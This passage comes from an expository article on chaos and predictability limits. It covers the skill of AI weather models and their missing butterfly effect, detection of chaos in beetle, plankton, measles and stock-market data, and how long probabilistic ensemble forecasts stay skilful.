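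Many AI models also underestimate extremes because they are trained to minimize squared error. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 40 m/s to one of two towns, with equal chances, and leave the other with 10 m/s. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 25 m/s for both towns, although neither will get that wind speed. AI ensembles avoid this by producing several sharp forecasts instead of one average.

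Beucler and colleagues also warn that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking events. These events lie outside the range of past weather, so an AI model has no examples of them to learn from, while the equations of motion used in physics-based models still hold.

### Hindcasts that last a month

Vonich and Hakim made the most direct challenge to the two-week limit by optimising starting states for GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. They used a version with a grid spacing of one degree, about 110 km at the equator. A computer can work backwards through a neural network to find how each starting value affects the forecast's error. An adjoint model does the same for a physics-based model, but needs much more computation.

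Vonich and Hakim began with ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere, ran a forecast and compared it with the weather that followed. They then adjusted every starting value in the direction that reduced the error:

new starting state = old starting state − η × (gradient of the forecast error)

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. They repeated this step 100 times for a two-day forecast, then lengthened the forecast by three days at a time. Optimising a long forecast all at once is much harder because its error depends on the starting state in a very complicated way.

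They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, using the 14 days of weather that followed each one. GraphCast had not trained on that year. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 start times, they used 32 days of later weather and more precise arithmetic. In these runs, the anomaly correlation for the 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33 days. The adjustments were only about as large as the typical error in an analysis.

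### Why a forecaster could not have made them

In these results, GraphCast followed the real weather for about four weeks when it started from optimised states close to the ones forecasters actually use. The results do not show that anyone could identify those states in advance, because the optimisation used the same weather that the hindcasts then reproduced. Useful skill ended at 27.5 days, within the 32-day window used for the optimisation. In the 14-day experiments, errors after day 14 grew about as fast as they do early in an ordinary forecast, so there was no evidence that the optimised states gave an unusually long horizon for weather outside the optimisation window.

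Chaos makes this kind of fitting easier. In the number-doubling system from the first section, each step moves the next binary digit of the starting number to the front. Anyone with a record of 30 coin tosses can write it as 30 binary digits, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and use them as the starting number. The system will then land in the upper half of its range for every head and the lower half for every tail. This is a perfect hindcast of a random process, but it would be useless for predicting the next toss.

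Matching the weather is a far harder test than matching coin tosses, because the model's path has to resemble whole global maps every six hours, and the starting state contains only 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32 days of maps. A poor model of large-scale weather could not have done it. But the later part of the match depended on very fine detail in the starting values. Vonich and Hakim found that 32-bit arithmetic gave diminishing returns for windows longer than 14 days. Such arithmetic stores an air temperature in steps of about 0.00003 °C, hundreds of times smaller than even the undetectable noise in Judt's experiment.

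A forecaster also could not reuse yesterday's adjustment, because the adjustments to temperature and wind lost most of their resemblance to earlier ones within a day or two. When Vonich and Hakim added the average of all 732 adjustments to each starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2 per cent. They leave open whether anyone can find good starting states in real time.

### Did the adjustments correct the analysis or the model?

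An adjustment can reduce the error by bringing the starting state closer to the real atmosphere or by compensating for a flaw in GraphCast. To distinguish the two, Vonich and Hakim started Pangu-Weather, a Huawei AI model with a different design, from the optimised states. At four days, the error fell by 21 per cent on average in Pangu-Weather, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse.

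If better analyses help both models equally and compensation for GraphCast's flaws helps only GraphCast, about a third of the four-day gain came from better analyses. The share could be higher, because Pangu-Weather could not use everything in the optimised states. GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart, but Pangu-Weather takes only one, omits vertical wind and needs the data on a finer grid. The share could also be lower, because both models were trained on ERA5 and may share some flaws, in which case an adjustment could help both without improving the analysis. A physics-based model would provide a more independent test, which Vonich and Hakim suggest for future work.

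At least one part of the adjustments probably corrects the analysis. On average, the adjustments strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon data independently suggest that ERA5 makes the high-level part of this flow too weak. But this average pattern accounts for only the 1 to 2 per cent gain, so it provides little evidence about whether the other adjustments are also corrections.

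### Long shadows and short horizons

Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors limited forecasts to two weeks, no starting state should lead to an accurate forecast a month ahead. They therefore suspect that these errors have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

*Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models* (Hakim, Vonich and Snyder, 2025) suggests instead that the optimised forecasts are shadowing trajectories, an explanation that leaves the two-week limit intact. Mathematicians have proved for certain chaotic systems that an undisturbed path can stay close to one that receives a tiny push at every step. Hakim and colleagues cite a computed path of Lorenz's three equations that an exact solution shadows for 850,000 time units. But finding that solution requires knowing the path first. A forecaster whose initial error is 10⁻²⁰ loses track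 of the same system after about 51 time units.

Clouds and storms too small for GraphCast's grid disturb the large-scale flow. A GraphCast trajectory could stay close to the real weather for a month even if nobody could predict those disturbances. The hindcasts suggest that each disturbance is small compared with what GraphCast gets right, but many small, unpredictable disturbances can still ruin a forecast made in advance.

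### Tests of the butterfly effect

AI models take little compute to run, which is an advantage for identical-twin experiments. In one such experiment by Vonich and Hakim, GraphCast behaved chaotically, with small differences doubling about once a day. This alone doesn't establish an intrinsic limit, which also requires errors to grow faster as they get smaller.

Selz and Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather lacked this behaviour. In 2026, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, they tested six AI models for it. They ran five forecasts with each model for 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America. The starting states differed by 0.1 per cent of the uncertainty in ECMWF's analyses. For comparison they ran ICON, a German physics-based model, on a 2.5 km grid that can represent thunderstorms directly.

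In ICON, the energy of the differences between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, so the differences in wind grew roughly 300-fold. An error that started at 0.1 per cent of today's uncertainty therefore reached about 30 per cent of it. The differences grew first at small scales and in areas of rain, mainly through the divergent wind, as expected from the three-stage account of error growth.

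The AI models behaved in two ways, partly depending on the computer chip:

| Model | Early growth of tiny errors | Where the errors grew | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | Very fast | In areas of rain | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors | Slow | In the same places as ordinary forecast errors | None |
| GraphCast and GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on graphics processors | Faster than normal, by varying amounts | Spread widely, as noise | 15–17 days for GraphCast and NeuralGCM; unclear for the others |

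The limit in the last column is the time the error took to reach a quarter of its saturation level as the initial error shrank. The 2.5 km version of ICON required too much computing power for these 45-day runs, so Selz and Craig used grids of 20 to 80 km.

The fast growth in the last group of AI models was mostly an artefact of rounding. Graphics processors usually run these models with fewer digits, and the rounding errors were larger than the differences Selz and Craig had introduced. When they ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared. None of the six models reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way.

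The tests covered one starting date, but the difference between the AI models and ICON was very large. Resolution alone does not explain it, because ICON still reproduced the main features of the butterfly effect on an 80 km grid, where its winds were about as smooth as those of most of the AI models.

This failure probably does little harm to everyday forecasts, because today's analyses contain errors a thousand times larger than those in the test, and AI models amplify errors of that size realistically. Selz and Craig mention a possible exception in rare weather patterns, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America, when small-scale errors may spread unusually strongly.

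### Models that produce their own ensembles

Most of those six models give a single forecast for each starting state. Newer ones generate ensembles by adding random numbers inside the network, which might represent uncertainty better. In September 2026, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues tested four of these newer models in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, using 50 forecasts from each for the same June day. At scales of 4,000 km or more, the forecasts spread apart at about the same rate as those in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

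The small-scale results are a weaker test of the butterfly effect than the paper's title suggests. At 400 km, the ensembles from AIFS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 began with differences near saturation, so they had no room for rapid growth. Only NeuralGCM's ensemble began well below that level, and its differences should have grown to saturation but did not.

Chen and colleagues also measured how energy moved between scales. In the physics-based ensemble, energy passed from small scales to larger ones over the following days. In AIFS and GenCast, the small scales gained energy instead, possibly because both models add random numbers with no spatial pattern. NeuralGCM, which calculates large-scale motion with physical equations, came closest to the expected transfer but had too little energy at small scales. A model can therefore score well on forecasts without representing the processes through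 which small errors spread.

### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause by training AI models to predict backwards in time. A forecasting network learns to predict tomorrow's weather from today's. They trained a second network of the same design to predict yesterday's weather from today's, and called its predictions backcasts.

Accurate backcasting should be practically impossible in a system with friction. Friction and mixing erase differences between states, so a calculation that runs backwards has to recreate those differences from almost nothing. In Lorenz's three equations, for example, running time backwards reverses the sign of each Lyapunov exponent, so the exponent of −14.572 becomes the fastest growth rate. A small error then grows about two million-fold per time unit, compared with 2.5-fold forwards.

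Yet the network trained on ERA5 produced useful backcasts for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. Observations keep correcting ERA5, so it is not a freely running system. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with data from a simplified climate model. Backcasting worked there too, although the gap between forecasts and backcasts was wider. In both experiments, the butterfly effect was missing from the forecasts and the backcasts.

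They suspected coarse-graining, since training data leave out small scales, fast changes and some variables. To test this they used a two-scale version of the ring model from the previous section, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design, half for forecasting and half for backcasting. Some received only the slow variables and others received everything, with time steps of three different lengths. The two extremes behaved very differently:

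| | Slow variables only, longest time step | All variables, shortest time step |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error in the slow variables | Small | About seven times larger |
| Backcasts | Useful | Blew up |
| Growth of tiny errors | Slow, at a rate independent of their size | Fast, and faster for smaller errors |

The network with complete data behaved much more like the real system than the coarse-grained network did, but its forecasts were much less accurate. It also had to predict the fast variables, and its errors in them grew quickly and spread to the slow variables. The coarse-grained network learned only the typical effect of the fast variables on the slow ones, and very small errors in its slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

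Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse-graining causes AI weather models to miss the butterfly effect and also gives them much of their surprising skill. It also helps explain how 40 years of data can be enough, when an older estimate was 10³⁰ years.

### A shorter time step

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same trade-off in a real weather model, Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally take as many 24-hour steps as possible and use the other networks for the remaining hours, but the researchers ran each network on its own. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour network for only 2.0 days. Tiny errors grew slowly in the 24-hour network, but in the 1-hour network they grew quickly at small scales and then spread to larger ones.

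Accumulated model error may also explain the drop from 9.3 days to 2.0. Each step adds some error, and the 1-hour network takes 48 steps to reach day two, while the 24-hour network takes nine steps to reach day nine. ECMWF chose 24-hour steps for its AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead partly to limit this accumulation. The 1-hour network's fast error growth was also not fully realistic. It did not consistently begin in areas of rain, and at the smallest scales the forecasts eventually differed by more than the real weather's variability allows. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call the growth "butterfly-like".

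The ring model provides better evidence because the researchers could change its variables and time step separately. When they left out the fast variables, even the shortest time step did not restore the butterfly effect.

Selz and Craig also blame the training data, but for a different reason. Every analysis contains errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in their test, so a network cannot learn from analyses how such small differences grow. This is probably true, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Coarse-grained networks trained on data from the simplified climate model and the ring model still lacked the butterfly effect, even though those data contained no analysis errors.

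Coarse-graining does not always remove the effect either, since ICON still showed it on an 80 km grid. But ICON calculates the effects of convection with a formula and advances in steps of a few minutes or less, so it still represents fast processes. An AI model that advances 6 or 24 hours at a time learns mainly the combined result of those processes.

### Evidence about the intrinsic limit

A coarse-grained AI model leaves out the error growth that would create an intrinsic limit, so identical-twin experiments with it cannot measure that limit. In the ring model, using the coarse-grained network's growth rate in the simple horizon formula would give a horizon about eight times too long. Pangu-Weather's apparently unlimited predictability is therefore not evidence that the atmosphere has no limit.

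The physics-based estimates could still be wrong, because they also depend on how well a model represents convection. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that disagreeing with a numerical model does not make an AI model wrong. Vonich and Hakim could be correct that small scales affect large-scale weather less than they do in physics-based models.

Today's forecast scores cannot show whether AI models have moved the limit, because the growth of small-scale errors dominates only once the initial uncertainty falls to about a tenth of its present level. A convincing test would need starting states that accurate, produced without knowledge of later weather. If AI forecasts from them regularly stayed useful for three or four weeks, the two-week estimate would be wrong.

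## Can chaos be detected in ecology, epidemics and economies?

Researchers have good evidence of chaos in some laboratory populations, weaker evidence in many wild ones and in measles before vaccination, and no convincing evidence in economic data. Chaos is harder to establish in these fields than in the weather because nobody has reliable equations for a fish population or a stock market. Researchers often have only a single series of perhaps a few hundred noisy measurements, from which they must infer what kind of system produced it.

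A population's irregular rises and falls may come from a few variables following fixed rules, in which case better measurements would allow accurate short-range forecasts. They may instead come from random shocks, which even perfect measurements of the population would not reveal in advance.

The fish-pond rule from an earlier section, x′ = 4x(1 − x), shows how easily chaos and randomness can be confused. The correlation between successive values is zero, as it is for random numbers, yet plotting each value against the next gives a perfect parabola. Most real systems have several variables, so a similar pattern would appear only in a plot with more dimensions, and some of those variables have never been measured.

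### Rebuilding a system from one variable

Delay embedding makes up for the missing variables with past values of the measured one. A single photograph of a pendulum shows its position but not which way it is moving, and a second photograph taken a moment later supplies the direction. In general, the researcher replaces each measurement x(t) with a list of m values:

x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ), …, x(t − (m − 1)τ)

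where τ is a fixed delay. Each list is a point in m-dimensional space, and the whole series traces out a path there.

Lorenz's equations show why this works. Since dX/dt = σ(Y − X), anyone who knows X and how fast it is changing can calculate Y. The rate of change of Y then gives Z, except when X is zero. A few closely spaced values of X are therefore almost always enough to estimate Y and Z. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that the method works for nearly all smooth systems if m is more than twice the attractor's dimension. The reconstructed path then has the same dimension and Lyapunov exponents as the original. But the theorem assumes unlimited, noise-free data from a system whose rules never change.

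### How many dimensions can a short series reveal?

A few deterministic variables produce an attractor of low dimension, whereas noise spreads into every dimension available. In 1983 the physicists Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia proposed measuring this by counting pairs of points. Let C(ε) be the fraction of all pairs that lie closer together than ε. Halving ε halves C if the points lie along a line, and quarters it if they cover a surface. In general

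C(ε) ∝ ε^D

where D is the correlation dimension, which researchers read off as the slope of log C against log ε. They then repeat the calculation with longer lists of delayed values. For noise, D keeps rising with m, but for a low-dimensional attractor it levels off.

Schreiber (1999) points out that any finite set of points has dimension zero. Every estimate is therefore an extrapolation from distances at which the data contain plenty of pairs to infinitely small ones. Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, calculated when the pairs run out. A series of 1,000 points has about 500,000 pairs. On a six-dimensional attractor, the fraction of pairs closer than a tenth of its diameter is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The researcher should therefore expect to find half a pair, which is not enough to measure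 a slope. For N points, the largest dimension that the data can support is

D_max = 2 log N / log(1/ρ)

where ρ is the distance, as a fraction of the diameter, below which the slope becomes reliable. For ρ = 0.1, the limits are:

| Number of points | Largest measurable dimension |
|---|---|
| 500 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 10 |

Estimating the dimension of an attractor with two more dimensions requires ten times as much data. A system with far more than six dimensions could give an estimate of about 6 from 1,000 points, so that estimate is not evidence of a six-dimensional attractor.

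The highest dimension that a data set can support depends on ρ. *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) notes that if the slope is already reliable at about a third of the diameter, 100,000 points could support a dimension of 23 instead of 10. The same review tested two simulated systems with true dimensions of 28 and 32. Both gave a clear straight line on the plot, but the slopes were too low. Even in a simple system, with an attractor of dimension 2, adding 5 per cent noise made most of the plot show the dimension of the noise.

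### Growing errors, failing forecasts and shuffled data

A researcher can estimate the Lyapunov exponent directly by finding similar states at different times in the record and measuring how fast they then diverge. This requires states that are close together, but in a record of 1,000 points, a given state typically has a neighbour within a tenth of the attractor's diameter only if the attractor's dimension is about 3 or less. Random shocks also push similar states apart, so the direct method can give a positive exponent for pure noise. The Jacobian method avoids this by fitting a rule to the data and calculating how much the rule itself stretches small differences, but the estimate then depends on the fitted rule.

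In 1990 the ecologists George Sugihara and Robert May proposed a test for chaos and applied it to measles, chickenpox and marine plankton. They forecast each series from similar past states and plotted the forecasts' skill against lead time. Skill starts high and then falls in a chaotic system, but it is the same at every lead time in a regular cycle with independent measurement errors, because those errors do not accumulate.

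Forecast skill can also fall with lead time in systems that are not chaotic. Suppose each value is 0.9 times the last plus a random shock. The best forecast then explains 81 per cent of the variance one step ahead, 35 per cent at five steps and 12 per cent at ten. Researchers therefore also check whether a nonlinear forecast beats the best linear one.

Surrogate data give a more general way to rule out simple explanations. *Surrogate time series* (Schreiber and Schmitz, 2008) describes the standard test of whether linear noise could have produced a series. A computer splits the series into waves, keeps the strength of each and randomises its timing, which gives an artificial series with the same linear correlations but no other structure. A refinement also preserves the original set of values. The researcher makes, say, 19 surrogates and calculates the same nonlinear statistic, such as forecast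 error, for all 20 series. If the real series were also linear noise, it would have the smallest forecast error only one time in 20.

Schreiber and Schmitz illustrate the method with a series they made by applying the 0.9 rule above and then cubing every value. Cubing exaggerated ordinary fluctuations into sudden bursts, which might suggest a large group of neurons that occasionally fire together. The surrogates have the same bursts, so chaos isn't needed to explain them. A series that does differ from its surrogates could still be nonlinear noise, or the rules behind it could have changed partway through.

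### Beetles and plankton in the laboratory

The strongest evidence of chaos in a living population comes from an experiment that did more than analyse a series after the event. Costantino, Desharnais and colleagues (1997), in *Chaotic dynamics in an insect population*, studied flour beetles, which eat their own eggs and pupae. Their model follows the numbers of larvae (L), pupae (P) and adults (A) in steps of two weeks:

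L(t + 1) = b A(t) exp(−c₁L(t) − c₂A(t))

P(t + 1) = (1 − μ₁) L(t)

A(t + 1) = P(t) exp(−c₃A(t)) + (1 − μ₂) A(t)

Here b is the birth rate, μ₁ and μ₂ are death rates, and the two exponential terms give the chances that eggs and pupae escape cannibalism. The model predicted that if many adults died, changing the rate at which pupae became adults would take the population from a steady state to cycles and then to chaos. The researchers imposed these conditions on real beetles, and the populations changed as predicted.

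*Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* argues that exponents calculated from a fitted model depend heavily on the choice of model. This criticism is fair for studies that fit a model to one existing series. It applies less to the beetle experiments, because a badly wrong model would have been unlikely to predict the whole sequence of changes.

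Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008), in *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, looked for chaos in a much more complex community, a food web from the Baltic Sea. It was kept in 90 litres of water in a laboratory tank at about 20 °C, with 16 hours of light and 8 of darkness each day. Researchers had counted its ten groups of organisms twice a week for 2,319 days, giving 690 data points per group. The numbers varied over several orders of magnitude even though conditions outside the food web stayed much the same from day to day.

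A neural network explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in most groups a few days ahead, but much less after 15 to 30 days. It soon outperformed the best linear model for every group. The direct method gave similar Lyapunov exponents for all nine series it could analyse, averaging 0.057 per day. A separate estimate from a fitted model, which random shocks should not inflate, was 0.04 per day, with a lower confidence limit of 0.03.

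At 0.057 per day, an error doubles every 12 days and grows only about fourfold in 25 days. Since the differences levelled off after 20 to 30 days, they must have started at roughly a quarter of their final size. The 15-to-30-day horizon is therefore a practical limit. If the food web follows fixed rules and a forecaster could learn them well enough, a tenfold cut in the initial error would extend the horizon by about 40 days.

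The 2008 experiment used a single tank. Telesh, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Chaos theory discloses triggers and drivers of plankton dynamics in stable environment*, ran a year-long experiment with replicate tanks and again found signs of chaos at several levels of the food web. The horizon also depends on the organism. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* reanalysed the 2008 results, defining the horizon as the lead time at which forecasts first explain less than 60 per cent of the variance. Small organisms all had short horizons, while those of larger organisms varied widely.

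### How common is chaos in the wild?

Ecologists had mostly stopped looking for chaos in wild populations by the mid-1990s. According to Quanta Magazine (2022), earlier studies had found it in only about 10 per cent of populations. A later survey classed one of 634 time series as chaotic. Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, suspected that the methods had caused these low counts, because most earlier studies had fitted models in which a population's next value depends only on its present one. Such models treat the effects of predators, competitors and food as noise.

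They first tried six detection methods on simulated series whose true nature they knew, with realistic lengths and noise. The direct Lyapunov method wrongly classed 66 per cent of the non-chaotic series as chaotic, and two other methods missed most of the chaotic ones. They applied the remaining three to 172 series from wild populations, each with 30 to 197 observations:

| Method | Chaotic simulations missed | Non-chaotic simulations classed as chaotic | Wild populations classed as chaotic |
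|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian Lyapunov exponent | 29% | 4% | 34% (58) |
| Recurrence analysis (how the series revisits earlier states) | 37% | 13% | 41% (71) |
| Permutation entropy (how evenly it uses different orderings of values) | 26% | 18% | 51% (87) |

The error rates allow a rough correction. If a fraction p of populations is chaotic, the Jacobian method should classify 0.71p + 0.04(1 − p) of them as chaotic. Setting this equal to 0.34 gives p = 0.45, and the other two methods give 0.56 and 0.59. These figures assume that the methods make errors as often on real populations as on the simulated ones, which nobody can check.

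When Rogers and colleagues restricted the Jacobian method to one dimension, the share of series classified as chaotic fell from 34 per cent to 10, which largely explains the earlier results. Without that restriction, they found chaos in about 80 per cent of plankton series, 43 per cent of insects, 29 per cent of bony fish, 18 per cent of birds and 16 per cent of mammals. Longer series were more likely to appear chaotic. The share rose to 58 per cent among series with at least 70 observations, and when the researchers shortened the chaotic series to 30 observations, 42 per cent were no longer classified as chaotic.

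The 172 series are not independent, because 33 of the 34 plankton series came from one place. Counting each location once reduces the chaotic share to 21 per cent. An exponent from such a short series also describes only how the population behaved in those years. Its sign is more reliable than its size, which would take about 10,000 observations to estimate precisely, according to *Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos*.

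Even so, the exponents follow a pattern that noise would not obviously produce. In the wild populations and in earlier laboratory experiments, they fall roughly in inverse proportion to the one-sixth power of body mass. An organism a million times heavier therefore has an exponent about a tenth as large, and its population should be predictable about ten times as far ahead.

A population subject to random shocks can still be chaotic and amplify small errors. In the simulations in *Plankton Communities Behave Chaotically Under Seasonal or Stochastic Temperature Forcings*, random changes in water temperature could make a plankton community chaotic even if it would otherwise have been steady.

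### Measles in London and Boston

Measles offers an unusually good test because doctors reported cases for decades and the main causes of its epidemics are simple. An epidemic infects most of the children who can catch the disease, then dies down until births supply enough new ones. Dalziel, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States*, modelled this in two-week steps:

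I(t + 1) = β(t) · I(t)^0.975 · S(t)/N(t)

S(t + 1) = S(t) + births − I(t + 1)

I is the number of infected people, S the number who can still catch measles, N the population, and β the transmission rate, which changes with the seasons.

Researchers have known since the 1980s that equations of this kind become chaotic if the seasonal changes in transmission are large enough. But large changes also leave so few cases between epidemics that the disease dies out locally, as measles does in Niger. It therefore seemed that measles could not be chaotic and still persist in a city.

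Dalziel and colleagues fitted the model to 20 years of cases from 40 cities in the United States and 40 in England and Wales. All the British cities had negative Lyapunov exponents, and most had an epidemic every second year. For London, the model reproduced 20 years of epidemics from a wide range of starting values. Most of the American cities had positive exponents, so small changes in the number of people initially infected or susceptible led to different sequences of epidemics. The researchers attribute this to a slightly longer period of low transmission each summer. In their simulations, lengthening this period was enough to cause chaos without making the disease die out.

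Longer school holidays are a likely cause, but the researchers had no records of American holiday dates to check this. The exponents also come from the fitted model, so their accuracy depends on how well it captures the spread of measles. The close match between simulations and recorded cases over 20 years supports the model.

Birth rates and vaccination can change the pattern of measles epidemics. During the post-war baby boom, susceptible children accumulated faster, and two-year cycles became annual. *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* explains that vaccination has the same effect as a lower birth rate, which usually lengthens the time between epidemics. A forecaster who had learned the pattern from decades of cases would therefore start making errors soon after a vaccine arrived, even if the pattern had been perfectly regular.

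Epidemics of other childhood diseases can be irregular without being chaotic. In the model from *Characterizing the dynamics of rubella relative to measles*, random variation in infections produces irregular rubella cycles of about five to six years. A similar process may explain the three- to four-year cycles of whooping cough.

### How predictable are outbreaks?

Scarpino and Petri (2017), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, measured predictability without deciding whether a disease was chaotic. They used permutation entropy, which records only the order of neighbouring values. Three successive weekly counts can come in six orders, such as lowest–middle–highest. If p is the share of the time that each order occurs, the predictability of a series that uses d values at a time is

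χ = 1 − (−Σ p log p)/log(d!)

It is 0 if all the orders are equally common and 1 if only one occurs. If only two of the six orders occurred, equally often, it would be 0.61.

The researchers applied this measure to more than 25 years of weekly American data on nine diseases, including influenza, measles, polio and dengue. Over periods about as long as one outbreak, most of the diseases were fairly predictable. Over longer periods the score fell, at a different rate for each disease. *EpiFlow* (2026), which applies the measure to disease signals in wastewater, describes a significant drop beyond 10 to 16 weeks.

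Those weeks are the length of the data window, not a forecast lead time, so they do not give a predictability horizon. Part of the fall may also be an artefact, because a short window contains too few orderings for even pure noise to show its full entropy. Scarpino and Petri tried to exclude this by comparing the data with random models, whose predictability was lower and did not fall in the same way. They conclude that the rules of an epidemic change as people alter their behaviour, gain immunity or move around. Measles, for example, became less predictable in the United States after vaccination began. More past data should improve a forecast when the rules are fixed, but some old epidemic data describe rules that no longer apply.

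### Stock returns and the BDS test

Economists began looking for chaos in the 1980s, hoping that a few variables might explain movements that looked random. William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman developed the BDS test from the correlation dimension. Let C₁(ε) be the chance that two returns from different days differ by less than ε, and C_m(ε) the chance that two runs of m consecutive returns match this closely on every day. If returns are independent, then

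C_m(ε) = C₁(ε)^m

If the two sides clearly differ, past returns carry some information about later ones. Economists usually fit a linear model first, then apply the test to what the model leaves unexplained.

Scheinkman and Blake LeBaron used these methods on weekly American stock returns and in 1989 reported evidence of nonlinear dependence. Interest in chaos had grown after the stock market crash of October 1987, and some people took such results as a sign of chaos. But the BDS test detects almost any kind of dependence. Calm and turbulent days in the market each tend to cluster together, and in 1991 the economist David Hsieh concluded that this changing volatility, rather than chaos, was the likely cause of the results.

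To see how volatility produces such a result, suppose a market spends half its time in long calm spells, when daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, and half in long turbulent spells, when it is 2 per cent. Every return is a random draw with a mean of zero. For ε = 0.5 per cent, C₁ is 0.26, so independent returns would give C₂ = 0.068. The actual value is 0.091, a third higher, because two calm days in a row often match two other calm days. With enough data, the test would firmly reject independence. A forecaster could predict whether tomorrow's movement is likely to be large, but could predict its direction no better than chance.

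Dimension estimates are no more convincing. Weekly returns over 23 years amount to about 1,200 points, for which the Eckmann–Ruelle limit is 6.2, so a result of 5 or 6 would mean little. *Estimating fractal dimensions* includes an Indian stock index among its examples of unsuitable data. Two methods gave very different dimensions for the index. Simple chaos in prices would also be unlikely to last, because traders who could forecast it would change the prices by trading on it.

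### When the tests find nothing

A negative result is informative only if the test would probably have detected chaos that was present. Toker, Sommer and D'Esposito (2020), in *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature*, combined several tests in a procedure designed for noisy data and concluded that variations in heart rate are random rather than chaotic. When Rogers and colleagues tried the same procedure on short simulated series, it missed 73 per cent of the chaotic ones. A heart recording can contain many thousands of beats, so a negative result from such a recording is much stronger evidence against chaos than a negative result from 50 annual counts of a bird population.

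Measuring too rarely can also hide chaos. In the number-doubling system, someone who records nine decimal places at every thirtieth step will see numbers that look random, because each measurement is too imprecise to predict the next. Annual counts of an insect population could miss chaos for the same reason.

The tests also provide little evidence about chaos with many dimensions. A weather station's daily pressure readings over 27 years amount to about 10,000 points, enough to detect chaos of about 8 dimensions, but the atmosphere has far more. Someone with only this record could find no sign of low-dimensional chaos and conclude that the weather is random. Meteorologists can still forecast it because they have equations and measure conditions in many places at once. An economy could likewise be chaotic in thousands of variables without any test on a price index revealing it.

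A negative result from a long, clean record rules out an attractor of two or three dimensions, so the record alone cannot give accurate forecasts. If the system is chaotic in a hundred dimensions, knowing that its rules are deterministic does not help a forecaster who has only the record. That forecaster can do no better than treat the unexplained part as random.

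## What stays predictable after the horizon has passed?

A predictability horizon depends on what is being forecast as well as on the system, so forecasts of some quantities can still succeed after forecasts of others fail. In the fish pond from the section on model error, where a population of x becomes 4x(1 − x) the next week, a forecaster who knows x to one part in a million can predict the population for only about 20 weeks.

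The same forecaster can still predict averages and probabilities. Over any 100 weeks, the mean population will almost certainly lie between 0.4 and 0.6 of the maximum. The chance that the population exceeds 0.9 of the maximum in a given week is about 20 per cent, however far ahead that week is. The forecaster can also predict how the population will respond to an outside change. If something lowers the constant 4 to 3.83, the population eventually settles into a three-week cycle of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96.

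Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, divided climate forecasts into two kinds. Predictions of the first kind start from the present state and follow events in order, for example to find whether next winter will be colder than normal. Predictions of the second kind describe how a change in conditions, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide, would alter the system's statistics. They do not depend on today's weather, but they become forecasts of the next century only if someone also predicts that carbon dioxide will double.

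Lorenz noticed that the two kinds of prediction conflict. If slow changes in the ocean make the next decade predictable from the present state, then that decade is not typical of the long run. A researcher who wants to know the long-run effect of carbon dioxide must therefore simulate a period longer than the horizon for predictions from the present state.

### Probabilities after single forecasts fail

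Once a single forecast's average squared error passes half the saturation level, always predicting the seasonal average would score better. Craig and Selz found that ECMWF's real forecasts reach that point after seven days. An ensemble avoids this because its average drifts back towards the seasonal average as its members diverge. If 45 of 100 members show an unusually cold week when 33 would be normal, the forecast is still informative, even though no member has the daily weather right. Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of Weather and Climate*, argues that weather and climate prediction should fundamentally be about probability distributions.

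Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, measured how long this information lasts. They took 107 ECMWF forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013, each with 51 members running for 32 days, and scored them with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − F_obs(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be no higher than x, and F_obs(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value. A perfect forecast scores zero. The horizon here is the lead time at which the ensemble no longer scores significantly better than a forecast made from past weather at the same time of year.

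For conditions at a single moment and place, the horizon was about 16 to 23 days. It was longer for averages over time and for large-scale patterns, as these results for about 1.5 km above sea level show:

| Quantity and region | Single moment | Eight-day average | Single moment, only patterns above about 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, northern hemisphere | 23 days | Over 28 | Over 32 |
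| Temperature, southern hemisphere | 16.5 | 25 | 23 |
| Temperature, tropics | 22 | Over 28 | 26.5 |
| West–east wind, northern hemisphere | 17 | 23 | 27.5 |
| West–east wind, southern hemisphere | 15.5 | 20 | 19.5 |
| West–east wind, tropics | 21.5 | 26 | 25 |

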